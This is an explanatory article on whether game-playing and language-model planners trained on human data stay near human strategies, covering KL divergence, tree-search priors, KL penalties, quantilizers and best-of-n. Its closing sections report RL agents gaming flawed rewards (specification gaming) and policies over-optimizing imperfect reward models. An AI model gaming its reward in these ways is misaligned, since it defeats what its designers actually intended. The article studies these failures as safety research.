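# Do AI planners trained on human data stay close to human strategies?

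## What it means for a planner to stay near human strategies

A learned planner is a computer system that chooses its actions by looking ahead or reasoning in steps, guided by what it learned in training. Programs that play Go and chess are learned planners, and so are language models that work through a mathematics problem in writing before they answer. Many of these systems first learn to predict what a human player or writer would do next, and then search or further training pushes them towards whatever scores best. Researchers disagree about how much of what these systems learn from people remains in the finished system, partly because "close to human" can mean several things.

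### How a Go program chooses a move

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the program, which combines all the parts relevant to this question. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation, and the program has to select which ones to examine.

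A planner like AlphaGo uses a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy by imitation learning, which means training a neural network to predict what human demonstrators did. The training data was 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go Server. On positions outside the training data, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time.

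DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A win counted +1 and a loss −1. The copy learned through self-play, meaning that it played against earlier versions of itself. It won more than 80% of its games against the original. DeepMind used the improved copy's games to train another network to supply value estimates, which predict how well things will turn out from a given position.

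On its turn, AlphaGo uses its policy and value estimates to guide a tree search. It tries out sequences of moves and replies, and spends more effort on moves that lead to positions with good value estimates, or that the policy gave a high probability and the program has not yet examined much. When time runs out, it plays the move it has examined most often. The probabilities that a system gives to its options before it searches are its prior. AlphaGo's came from human games, so it has a human-data prior.

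Although the self-play network was stronger, it made a worse prior than the network trained on human moves. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people pick out a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best, which leaves the search fewer moves to explore.

In language models, the base model is the counterpart of the imitation network. It is trained only to predict text, before any training by reward. Its actions are tokens (words and pieces of words), and its prior is the probability it gives to each possible next token.

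### KL divergence and pass@k

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a human policy τ, with the sum running over the available actions a:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

Suppose that in some position people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and that training brings a program to play each half the time. Then D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats. D is 0 for identical policies, and it would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, if the program always played B. In general, if a program always takes an action that people choose with probability q, D is ln(1/q). This grows slowly as the action gets rarer, reaching 9.2 nats at one in 10,000, and is infinite only if the human policy gives the action zero probability.

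KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the human policy's moves instead of the program's gives 0.37 nats in the same example, so a KL figure means little unless its direction is known. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used two planning methods with opposite directions in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, and found that the choice was not critical for their purposes.

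The other quantity is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives pass@k for a single problem as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that the model solves it on one attempt. A model that almost always fails on one attempt may therefore still solve the problem when sampled many times. With p = 0.001 and k = 1,024, for example, the chance of at least one correct attempt is about 64%.

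In practice nobody knows p, and using a measured success rate in its place gives answers that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one.

Researchers use pass@k, the probability of solving a problem within k attempts, to test whether RL has expanded the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets a rise in first-attempt success without a rise at large k as a sign that RL has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce. If the model can now solve problems that it couldn't solve before in the same number of attempts, the paper treats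 that range as having expanded. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before RL and right after it. The base model succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts at these problems and solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

A model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked solutions by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Of 25 hard school-level problems that a base model had answered, 24 had at least one sound solution among the attempts. They also caution that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, even random typing would solve every problem. "Within reach of the base model" therefore always means within reach at a stated k.

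### Four measures of closeness

The simplest measure is how often a system's first choice matches the move a human made. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, applied it to amateur chess games on the website Lichess. Maia, a network they trained on human games, matched up to 52.9% of moves. Leela, which learned by self-play, reached 46.0%, and the search program Stockfish matched 33–41%, depending on how deep it searched. The Stockfish of that time matched people less often than the best version of Leela, even though Stockfish evaluated positions by rules that human experts had written and Leela had learned from no human games.

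A match rate counts a human's close second choice as a complete miss. Its practical maximum is also below 100%, because players at different levels choose different moves. Easy positions inflate the rate, since every model matched more often when there was only one good move, such as recapturing a piece. Players may also later prefer a different move from the one they made. In an informal game against AlphaGo, the European champion Fan Hui played one move, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred the reply that AlphaGo had predicted.

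The probability that a human-trained model gives to the chosen action is a more discriminating measure. It separates a plausible second choice from a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo itself put the probability of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. For written solutions, Yue and colleagues use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A low value means that the model could easily have written the text itself.

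Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can hide a single unusual step. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.11. Replacing one token with a step to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises perplexity only to 1.12, even though that step may be the only original idea in the solution. Perplexity can also miss a plan nobody has tried if it consists of a long series of ordinary steps. The probabilities are also only a model's estimates of what people would do, and they are probably least accurate for rare actions, where the model had few examples to learn from.

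KL divergence from a base model accounts for all the options a planner might choose, not only the one it chose, but averaging over many positions can hide the few that decide the outcome. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared base and RL-trained models token by token. It used a symmetric relative of KL, because KL can be undefined when one distribution leaves out options that the other includes. The two models hardly differed at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. The team then let the base model write, substituting the RL model's choice only where the two disagreed strongly. Replacing under 4% of tokens raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from about 8% to the RL model's 25%. When the RL model wrote instead, replacing about 5% of its tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to 8%.

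So results can differ greatly even when the average distance is small. A large distance at one point may also reflect little more than phrasing. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the divergence between base and RL-trained models peaked at the first two tokens of the answer, where RL had made openings such as "Okay" more likely. That opening affects what follows, but it is hardly a new way of solving equations. A base model is also an imperfect stand-in for people, since its training text may include reasoning written by other models.

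Experts can also judge whether a strategy is close to human ones, or one can search the records for anyone who has used it before. Neither method needs a model of human play, and both deal with strategies as people understand them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* distinguishes knowledge that machines and people share from knowledge that only machines have. But experts compare a move with what they are used to, and *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* observes that some of the recent shifts in Go openings look less "alien" against the game's longer history. Records leave out the moves that people considered and rejected. Recent records have a further problem, because strong Go programs have been available to everyone since 2017. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves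 have agreed with such a program's choices much more often since then, which suggests that people have been copying. A program may therefore resemble recent human games because the players learned from programs.

### Data or task

A planner that is close to people on all of these measures may be so because it learned from them. The task may also reward strategies that people had already found. For example, recapturing a piece is usually right, however the player learned.

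Results in Go suggest how much of a planner's resemblance to human players can come from the task alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, started from random play and learned from self-play, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that a network trained to imitate human games matched 54.3% of professional moves, while a self-taught network of the same size matched 49.0%. A larger self-taught network matched 51.3% after 40 days. Most of the resemblance was therefore available without human data. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard human corner sequences before it came to prefer previously unknown variants. Chess shows a similar pattern. In the Lichess comparison, the weakest version of Leela matched at most 26.3% of human moves and the strongest 46.0%, so its play became more human-like as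 it got stronger, even though it had no human games to imitate.

These figures do not show whether the human data or the task explains the resemblance to human play in a system like the first AlphaGo, which also used self-play and search. To find out, researchers could train the same system twice, changing only the human data and keeping the algorithm, reward, computing budget and random seed the same. One run would use the human examples. The other would use none, or would use examples in which an equally good alternative replaces some human habit. If both runs end up equally close to human strategies, the task explains the resemblance. If behaviour changes with the examples, the data explain it. Repeating both runs with more search or more RL would show whether the influence of the data fades.

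Training without human data is hardly an option for language models, because a model that has read no human text cannot read the problem, but researchers can edit the data. Wang and colleagues retrained a model from the same checkpoint, with the same recipe, data order and seed, after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of its training text. "Okay" had opened 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in that model's data. The choice between the two words is irrelevant to the mathematics. Yet when the researchers made the model begin its answer with "Chicken", accuracy on a standard set of problems was 2.4% without the edit and 37.2% with it.

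The experiment isolates the effect of training data in general, not of human data in particular. Removing "okay" from the last stage of training did not remove its effect. Answers that the researchers forced to begin with "Okay" still scored 38.3%, probably because the model had picked up the association earlier. Researchers who delete human examples only from the last stage could easily and mistakenly conclude that those examples never mattered.

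### Why the distance matters

Human data may hold a system back. The AlphaGo Zero paper says that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems that learn from them, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited the new program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Imitation also brings in human errors; Maia predicted amateurs' blunders better than Leela did. With language models, the ceiling could come from RL itself, which can only reinforce what the model happens to try. If the base model finds a solution once in a million attempts and training samples eight attempts per problem, as in some of the runs by Yue and colleagues, that solution will almost never be rewarded.

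Some researchers want planners to stay close to human strategies. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that machines' approaches to problems may be "uninterpretable, hard to learn from, or even dangerous for humans to follow". Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local human convention rather than a solution it worked out by playing against itself. The convention works because other drivers expect it, even if a better one is possible.

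Designers can also deliberately keep a planner close to a human-trained policy by subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from that policy (a KL penalty). The penalty depends on the probabilities of actions, not their consequences, so it discourages actions that people almost never take but does little to discourage common ones, even when they are harmful.

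## Theory of how a learned prior steers a tree search

The tree search in AlphaGo and its successors effectively contains the kind of KL penalty that designers elsewhere add deliberately, because of how the prior enters the formula that decides which move to examine next. The same formula shows how quickly more search weakens the prior's influence, and where more search doesn't weaken it.

### One simulation

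The search consists of many simulations. Each one follows a single line of play from the current position, called the root, through a tree of positions that the program has already examined. AlphaGo Zero has the simplest version:

1. Starting at the root, the program picks a move by the selection rule below, picks the opponent's reply by the same rule, and carries on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
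2. The neural network takes this new position and returns a value estimate and a prior over the legal moves. The program adds the position to the tree and stores the prior.
3. The program goes back up the line it followed. For each move on it, it adds one to the visit count and averages the new value estimate into the move's value.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in self-play, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. The original AlphaGo evaluated positions in a more complicated way. Silver and colleagues explain in the first AlphaGo paper that it averaged two estimates for each new position, one from its value network and one from playing the game out to the end with a fast, weak policy.

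### The selection rule

At every position in the tree, the program chooses the move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have taken the move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). P is the move's prior probability. n is the number of simulations that have taken this move from this position, and N is the total for all moves from the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores, and was 5 in AlphaGo.

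The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it through √N. The prior therefore determines most choices early in a search, and the values determine most of them later. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the most-visited move instead of the one with the highest Q, because a single misleading evaluation affects visit counts less.

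DeepMind seems to have found this formula by trial and error. Weichart (2025) notes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the older rule it resembles used no prior, had a bonus of c · √(log N / (1 + n)), and came with a proof that the search converges to the best action. Nobody had given a complete proof for the AlphaGo version.

### What the visit counts approximate

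Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, supplied a justification afterwards. They considered the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · KL(P, π), with λ_N = c · √N / (number of actions + N)

The first part is the expected value of following π. The second is a KL penalty for departing from the prior, with the average taken over the prior's probabilities instead of π's. To solve the problem, one sets the derivative with respect to each π(a) equal to a common constant α, since the probabilities have to add up to one. This gives Q(a) + λ_N · P(a)/π(a) = α, and so

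π(a) = λ_N · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

The constant α lies above the highest Q, at whatever level makes the probabilities sum to one.

The selection rule has the same form. If we count each move's share of the visits as (1 + n) / (number of actions + N), which credits every move with one extra visit, the selection score is exactly Q + λ_N · P / (visit share). A move with too few visits scores higher than the others, so the next simulation goes there and its share rises. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes the exact solution as essentially the policy that makes all the scores equal. Grill and colleagues proved that the program always selects a move whose visit share is no larger than its probability in the exact solution. If that solution stays constant during the search, every move's visit share ends up within (number of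 actions − 1) / (number of actions + N) of its probability in the solution. For two moves and 1,000 simulations, that is about 0.1 percentage points.

Once N is well above the number of possible moves, λ_N is close to c/√N, so running 100 times as many simulations cuts the weight of the penalty to a tenth. With two moves and c = 1.5, λ_N is about 0.15 after 100 simulations and 0.015 after 10,000. The prior matters while λ_N is large compared with the differences in value between moves.

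Grill and colleagues also tested the idea on MuZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that learns its own model of the game. They replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in both search and training. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the change helped a great deal at 5 simulations per step. From about 24 simulations, the two versions performed similarly, as expected if the visit shares approach the exact solution. Newer programs compute such a solution directly. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a variant of AlphaZero whose search chooses moves by a regularised improvement of the prior, recalculated from the values found so far.

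### A better move with a prior of 0.0001

Suppose a position offers two moves, A with a prior of 0.9999 and B with a prior of 0.0001. B's prior is the probability AlphaGo gave to a human playing move 37 against Lee Sedol. B is better by 0.1, but the program can only find this out by trying it.

If B starts with the same value as A, the search first visits B when B's bonus exceeds A's, which happens when 0.0001 · (1 + N) exceeds 0.9999. This takes about 10,000 simulations, regardless of the constant c.

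Programs often start untried moves at a lower value. If B starts 0.1 below A and c = 1.5, B's bonus must also make up that 0.1, and the search first visits B after about 460,000 simulations. With AlphaGo's constant of 5, it would first visit B after about 58,000.

If the program already knew that B was better by 0.1, the exact solution would give B half the weight after only about 900 simulations. The same calculation for other priors shows how differently these quantities behave:

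| Prior of the better move | First visit, equal starting values | First visit, starting 0.1 lower | Half the weight, if the advantage is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 190 | 860 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6,300 | 890 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 460,000 | 900 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 45 million | 900 |

The size of the prior matters a great deal before the program has a value for a move, and hardly at all afterwards. With the lower starting value, a move that is ten times rarer eventually needs a hundred times as many simulations before the program first tries it. The prior therefore has its strongest effect through the moves that the program never tries. The formula for λ_N alone can mislead here, because it describes how the program weighs values it already has.

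A known advantage outweighs the prior so easily because of the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence between the prior and an even split between A and B is 0.69 nats when the average is taken over the prior, as it is here, and 3.9 nats when it is taken over the even split. If the penalty used the second direction with the same λ_N, B would need about 19,000 simulations to get half the weight.

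The form of the bonus also matters. Grill and colleagues analysed a version of the older rule with the prior added, c · √(P · log N / (1 + n)). Its penalty also fades roughly as 1/√N, but log N grows so slowly that, with c = 1.5 and a starting value 0.1 lower, B would get its first visit only after more than 10¹⁹ simulations.

B also needs more than a first visit to be chosen. If that visit reveals B's advantage, nearly all further simulations go to B, but it becomes the most visited move only after about as many visits as A already has. In its matches, AlphaGo partly compensated for this delay by searching longer when the most visited move and the highest-value move differed. If the first evaluation instead wrongly puts B 0.1 below A, B gets its second visit only after about 1.8 million simulations.

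Plans that need several unusual moves are even harder to find. Suppose B must be followed, after a forced reply, by another move whose prior is 0.0001, and B looks exactly as good as A until the search tries that second move. B's share of the visits then stays near 0.0001, and the position after the reply needs 10,000 visits before the second move gets one, which takes about 100 million simulations.

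The size of the handicap depends on the starting value of untried moves. In AlphaGo Zero they start at 0, so a player who is slightly ahead, with a position worth +0.1, faces the handicap in the example. When a player is behind, untried moves start with a higher value than the ones already examined, so the search spreads out. Grill and colleagues describe a search that starts untried moves at the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, which can make the handicap much larger.

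A strong program can reach some of these numbers if it has enough time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, examined 80,000 chess positions per second in matches at one minute per move. At one position per simulation, 460,000 simulations take about six seconds. In training, however, AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations per move, so it would never visit B.

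### Random noise and retraining

In self-play, these programs add random noise to the prior at the root. AlphaGo Zero used

P = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · η

where p is the network's own prior and η is a set of random probabilities that add up to one. DeepMind drew η from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the probability on a few moves, different ones each time. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaGo Zero paper that the noise "ensures that all moves may be tried", while the search can still overrule the bad ones. For chess and shogi, where a typical position offers fewer moves than in Go, AlphaZero used larger parameters, 0.3 and 0.15.

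In the example, with 1,600 simulations, c = 1.5 and a starting value 0.1 lower, a move needs a prior of about 0.23% to get a single visit. In a Go position, this kind of noise raises any given neglected move's prior above that level in roughly 6% of searches. That happens often over the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days of training.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that in informal tests of the Go program KataGo, the search could drop a good move that the noise had brought in because the move looked bad at first. KataGo therefore gives each root move it has tried at least √(2 · P · N) visits, where P is the move's prior, including the noise, and N is the total number of visits. A move with a prior of 1% gets at least 4 visits in a search of 800. Since most moves that the noise brings in really are bad, KataGo removes these extra visits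 from the training data afterwards, unless the move turned out well enough to justify them.

Frankston and Howard get a similar effect by allocating simulations in proportion to the prior, with some randomness in the rounding, instead of using the selection rule. In a search of 1,000 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.0001 has about a 10% chance of getting one. A move that gets none has a probability of zero in the search's result.

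Noise has a lasting effect because the program learns from its searches. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly trained its network to predict the share of visits each move received in a search, and the retrained network then supplied the prior for the next round of games. If the noise leads the search to a good move, that move starts the next round with a higher prior, so the search is more likely to try it again. Small departures can accumulate this way. A move whose prior doubled each round would go from 0.0001 to more than one half in 13 rounds.

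The KL penalty in each search therefore measures the distance from the latest prior, which may already be far from the first one, so it does not tie the program to the policy it started with. In the original AlphaGo, by contrast, the prior stayed the same however many games the program had played, so every search started from human preferences.

Retraining can move much of what a search finds into the prior. KataGo learns the same way as AlphaGo Zero, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's policy network is competitive with top professionals even without search. But only a comparison of programs that start from human games with programs that start from random play can show whether they end up playing the same way.

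Without enough exploration, retraining can also make the problem worse. Grill and colleagues point out that the training target improves only for moves the search has visited at least once. An unvisited move has a visit share of zero, and training on that share lowers its prior further.

One remedy is the Gumbel variant of AlphaZero. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes it, the program randomly samples distinct candidate actions at the root, with probabilities that depend on the prior, and eliminates the weaker ones in stages. In the training target, it uses the value network's estimates for unvisited actions instead of zeros. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) accepts such estimates for improving the policy but warns against acting on them, because they can give unvisited actions a large total probability. This could be disastrous in a game where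 one bad move loses immediately, so the paper's method plays only actions it has visited.

### When a language model proposes the candidates

In Go, the program can list every legal move, and the network gives each one a probability above zero. The proofs by Grill and colleagues rely on this. A language model that plans in sentences has too many possible next steps to list, so it writes a few candidates and the search chooses among them. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) compares such planners with older search algorithms that generate only some of the successors of a position.

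If the model leaves out a step, that step's P is effectively zero, so its bonus stays at zero however large N becomes. More simulations only improve the choice among the steps the model proposed. If a planner samples 16 candidates independently, and each sample has a probability of 0.0001 of being the best step, the chance that the best step is among them is 0.16%. The planner would need about 6,900 samples to raise that chance to 50%.

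*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) uses a search of this kind, with 16 proposals per position and AlphaGo's value of c = 5. Each proposal's prior is the exponential of its tokens' average log-probability. This formula can give a rare step a high prior once the model has proposed it. For example, a ten-token step with a total probability of 0.0001 has a prior of 0.0001 to the power of one tenth, or about 0.40. Habit therefore limits such a search mainly through which steps the model proposes, and much less through their priors.

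Calling the model again can help, but only where the algorithm allows it. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026), a planner searches for small changes to a person's data that would reverse an automated decision. Each call to the model produces several proposals, and the prompt lists recent proposals and whether they worked, which can lead the model to propose something different. The planner can request more proposals at the last level before its depth limit. At earlier levels, it calls the model again only if a position has no successors yet, so a first step missing from the original list usually stays missing.

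Other designers add options that do not depend on the model. *SCOUT* (2026) plans how a robot should move objects that block its view of a target. A language model suggests which objects to move and in which direction. In case it omits a useful object or direction, the program adds a few fallback actions calculated from the geometry of the scene, such as pulling the blocking object forward. These actions widen the search, but they reflect the designers' own ideas about what might be useful, so they do not necessarily make it less human.

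A learned policy can shorten the list of candidates a planner has to score. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studies robots in which a trained policy proposes sequences of movements and a second network, the world model, predicts their outcomes. Without the policy, the planner has to score hundreds of candidates at every step, most of them irrelevant. When the policy proposed the candidates, success on seven tasks peaked at 16 candidates and did not improve with more. The peak alone does not show whether further samples from the same policy added little that was new or the world model was unable to pick out the better ones.

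The theory applies even less to language models that run the whole search themselves, deciding in text what to try next, because no bonus grows for the options they neglect. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models on tasks with a fixed number of attempts. In a tree with misleading branches, a model that entered one followed it to the end, however poor the branch was. In a logic puzzle, models changed only a few variables of their first guess at a time. Simple algorithms that explored widely before refining their best attempt outperformed the models, and their lead grew with more attempts.

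### Where the value estimates come from

All of these results take the value estimates as given. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves a policy as long as the estimates are accurate enough. If they are wrong about unfamiliar positions, a lower λ_N only makes the program follow the errors more closely. AlphaZero averages the estimates from many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that errors then tend to cancel out, but this does not remove an error that all the positions share. A network that undervalues a whole type of position will keep undervaluing it as the tree grows, until the search reaches the consequences.

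The estimates can also carry human influence. In the original AlphaGo, the fast policy that played games to the end had learned from 8 million positions in human games. The value network learned from 30 million of the program's own games, but human play shaped those too. Silver and colleagues had the human-trained policy play the opening part of each game, inserted one random move, and had an RL-trained copy of that policy finish the game. The value network therefore learned to predict the outcomes of games between policies first trained on human play, mostly from positions that such policies reach.

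More simulations reduce the weight of the prior, but they do not change the network that supplies the values. With unlimited search this would not matter, because the tree would reach the ends of games, where the rules determine the winner, but in practice the program stops long before that. Retraining can update the values as well as the prior, and DeepMind had begun to do this by the match against Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaGo Zero paper that they trained that version's value network on fast games played by the full program, including its search, and repeated the procedure several times.

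## Theory and tests of penalties for departing from a human-trained model

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, based on how far the model has moved from an anchor policy. The anchor is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's prior, it normally stays fixed, so even late in a long training run the penalty measures the model's total distance from its human-trained starting point.

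### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the anchor gives to a complete output x, such as a written solution, and let r(x) be the reward for that output. The training run looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

The coefficient β sets the reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the prior. This divergence is an average over the new policy's outputs, whereas the one implicit in AlphaGo's search is an average over the prior's outputs.

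The solution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve it for the reward, which gives r(x) = β · ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β · ln Z. When this replaces r(x) in the objective, π₀ cancels and what remains is

β · ln Z − β · D(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies at π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the anchor as a prior belief about what to write and the exponential factor as evidence, which makes π* the updated belief.

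Suppose the anchor gives action B a probability of 1 in 10,000 and action A the rest. A policy that always chooses B diverges from the anchor by 9.2 nats, which is a penalty of 0.92 units of reward if β is 0.1. At that β, the best policy chooses B half the time when B's reward is 0.92 higher than A's, because exp(9.2) is about 10,000. It chooses B 1.5% of the time when the advantage is 0.5, and 99% of the time when it is 1.4.

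Many reasoning tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the original model's odds of a correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the original model solved a problem once in a million attempts, the best policy would solve it 2.2% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 would raise this to 99.8%, so a modest change in the penalty can determine whether a rare solution becomes the usual one.

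But a weaker penalty does not remove every preference the model inherited from its anchor. Two correct solutions with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the anchor. If the anchor writes a textbook proof 100 times as often as an equally rewarded unusual one, the best policy does too, for any β above zero. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the anchor restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. To change the ratio between the two proofs, designers would have to reward something besides correctness, such as brevity.

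Training without a penalty corresponds to β = 0. All mixtures of the highest-scoring outputs then score equally well, and the details of the training run determine which of those outputs the model produces. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that reward alone does not encourage a model to keep its outputs varied, even if the reward is perfect. They list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers saw models lose fluency or diversity in this way.

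If π₀(x) is zero, π*(x) is also zero, however large the reward, because the penalty would otherwise be infinite. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so the practical barrier is that training may never sample the output. The once-in-a-million solution becomes nearly certain at β = 0.05 only if training samples it.

### What a budget of nats allows

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the divergence between two policies over a whole output equals the sum of their divergences at each step, averaged over outputs generated by the new policy. Making a 1-in-10,000 plan certain adds 9.2 nats of divergence, which averages only 0.009 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer. Nearly all of that divergence may occur at the one token where the plan begins.

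The table below shows the highest probability a policy can give to a behaviour within a total KL budget. The figures come from applying the KL formula to two outcomes, the behaviour happening or not happening.

| Total budget | Anchor does it 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 16% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 100% | 62% | 41% |
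| 10 nats | 100% | 100% | 76% |

A small limit on KL divergence from the human-trained model stops a rare behaviour from becoming the norm, but the planner can still show that behaviour far more often than the human-trained model would. With a limit of 0.1 nats, a once-in-a-million behaviour can become about 12,000 times as common.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit this multiplication directly. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises them. A q-quantilizer ranks the anchor's actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the anchor's probabilities. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the anchor. So if the designers left some harm out of the utility function, the expected amount of that harm is at most 1/q times what following the anchor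 would cause, or 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer.

A KL penalty limits a policy's average departure from the human-trained model, so the policy can stay ordinary in most respects and still take one strange action far more often than the model does. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the human-trained model. If the model takes an action once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer takes it at most 0.1% of the time, but another policy with the same KL divergence could take it 32% of the time.

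Taylor's bound covers a single choice. A planner that applied a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each of ten steps could make a particular ten-step plan 10 billion times as likely as it was under the anchor. According to MIRI, standard quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested networks that approximated quantilizers, using human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. Each agent received a flawed reward. In one task, a car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach the finish line quickly. Agents trained by RL scored highly on the flawed rewards but did worse than the quantilizers on the real aims. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly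 better at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car task and in a pinball game. Taylor's guarantee, which requires a limit on how far the given reward can understate an action's real value, applied only in the pinball task.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to improve on an anchor. The program draws n outputs from the anchor and keeps the one with the highest reward. No output can become more than n times as likely, because it first has to appear among the n draws. To calculate the KL divergence, rank all outputs by reward on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that the anchor's draws spread evenly over the scale. The best of n draws has density n · u^(n−1), and its divergence from the even spread is

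ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the anchor has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws rarely include the same output twice, as with long texts.

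### Optimising a reward model too far

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy producing the kinds of answers for which those predictions are reasonably accurate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a policy's performance changes as it moves away from its anchor. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. When they optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. This score followed d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n and d · (a − b · ln d) for RL, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from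 the anchor, and a and b are constants for a given reward model and method. The best-of-n curve therefore peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

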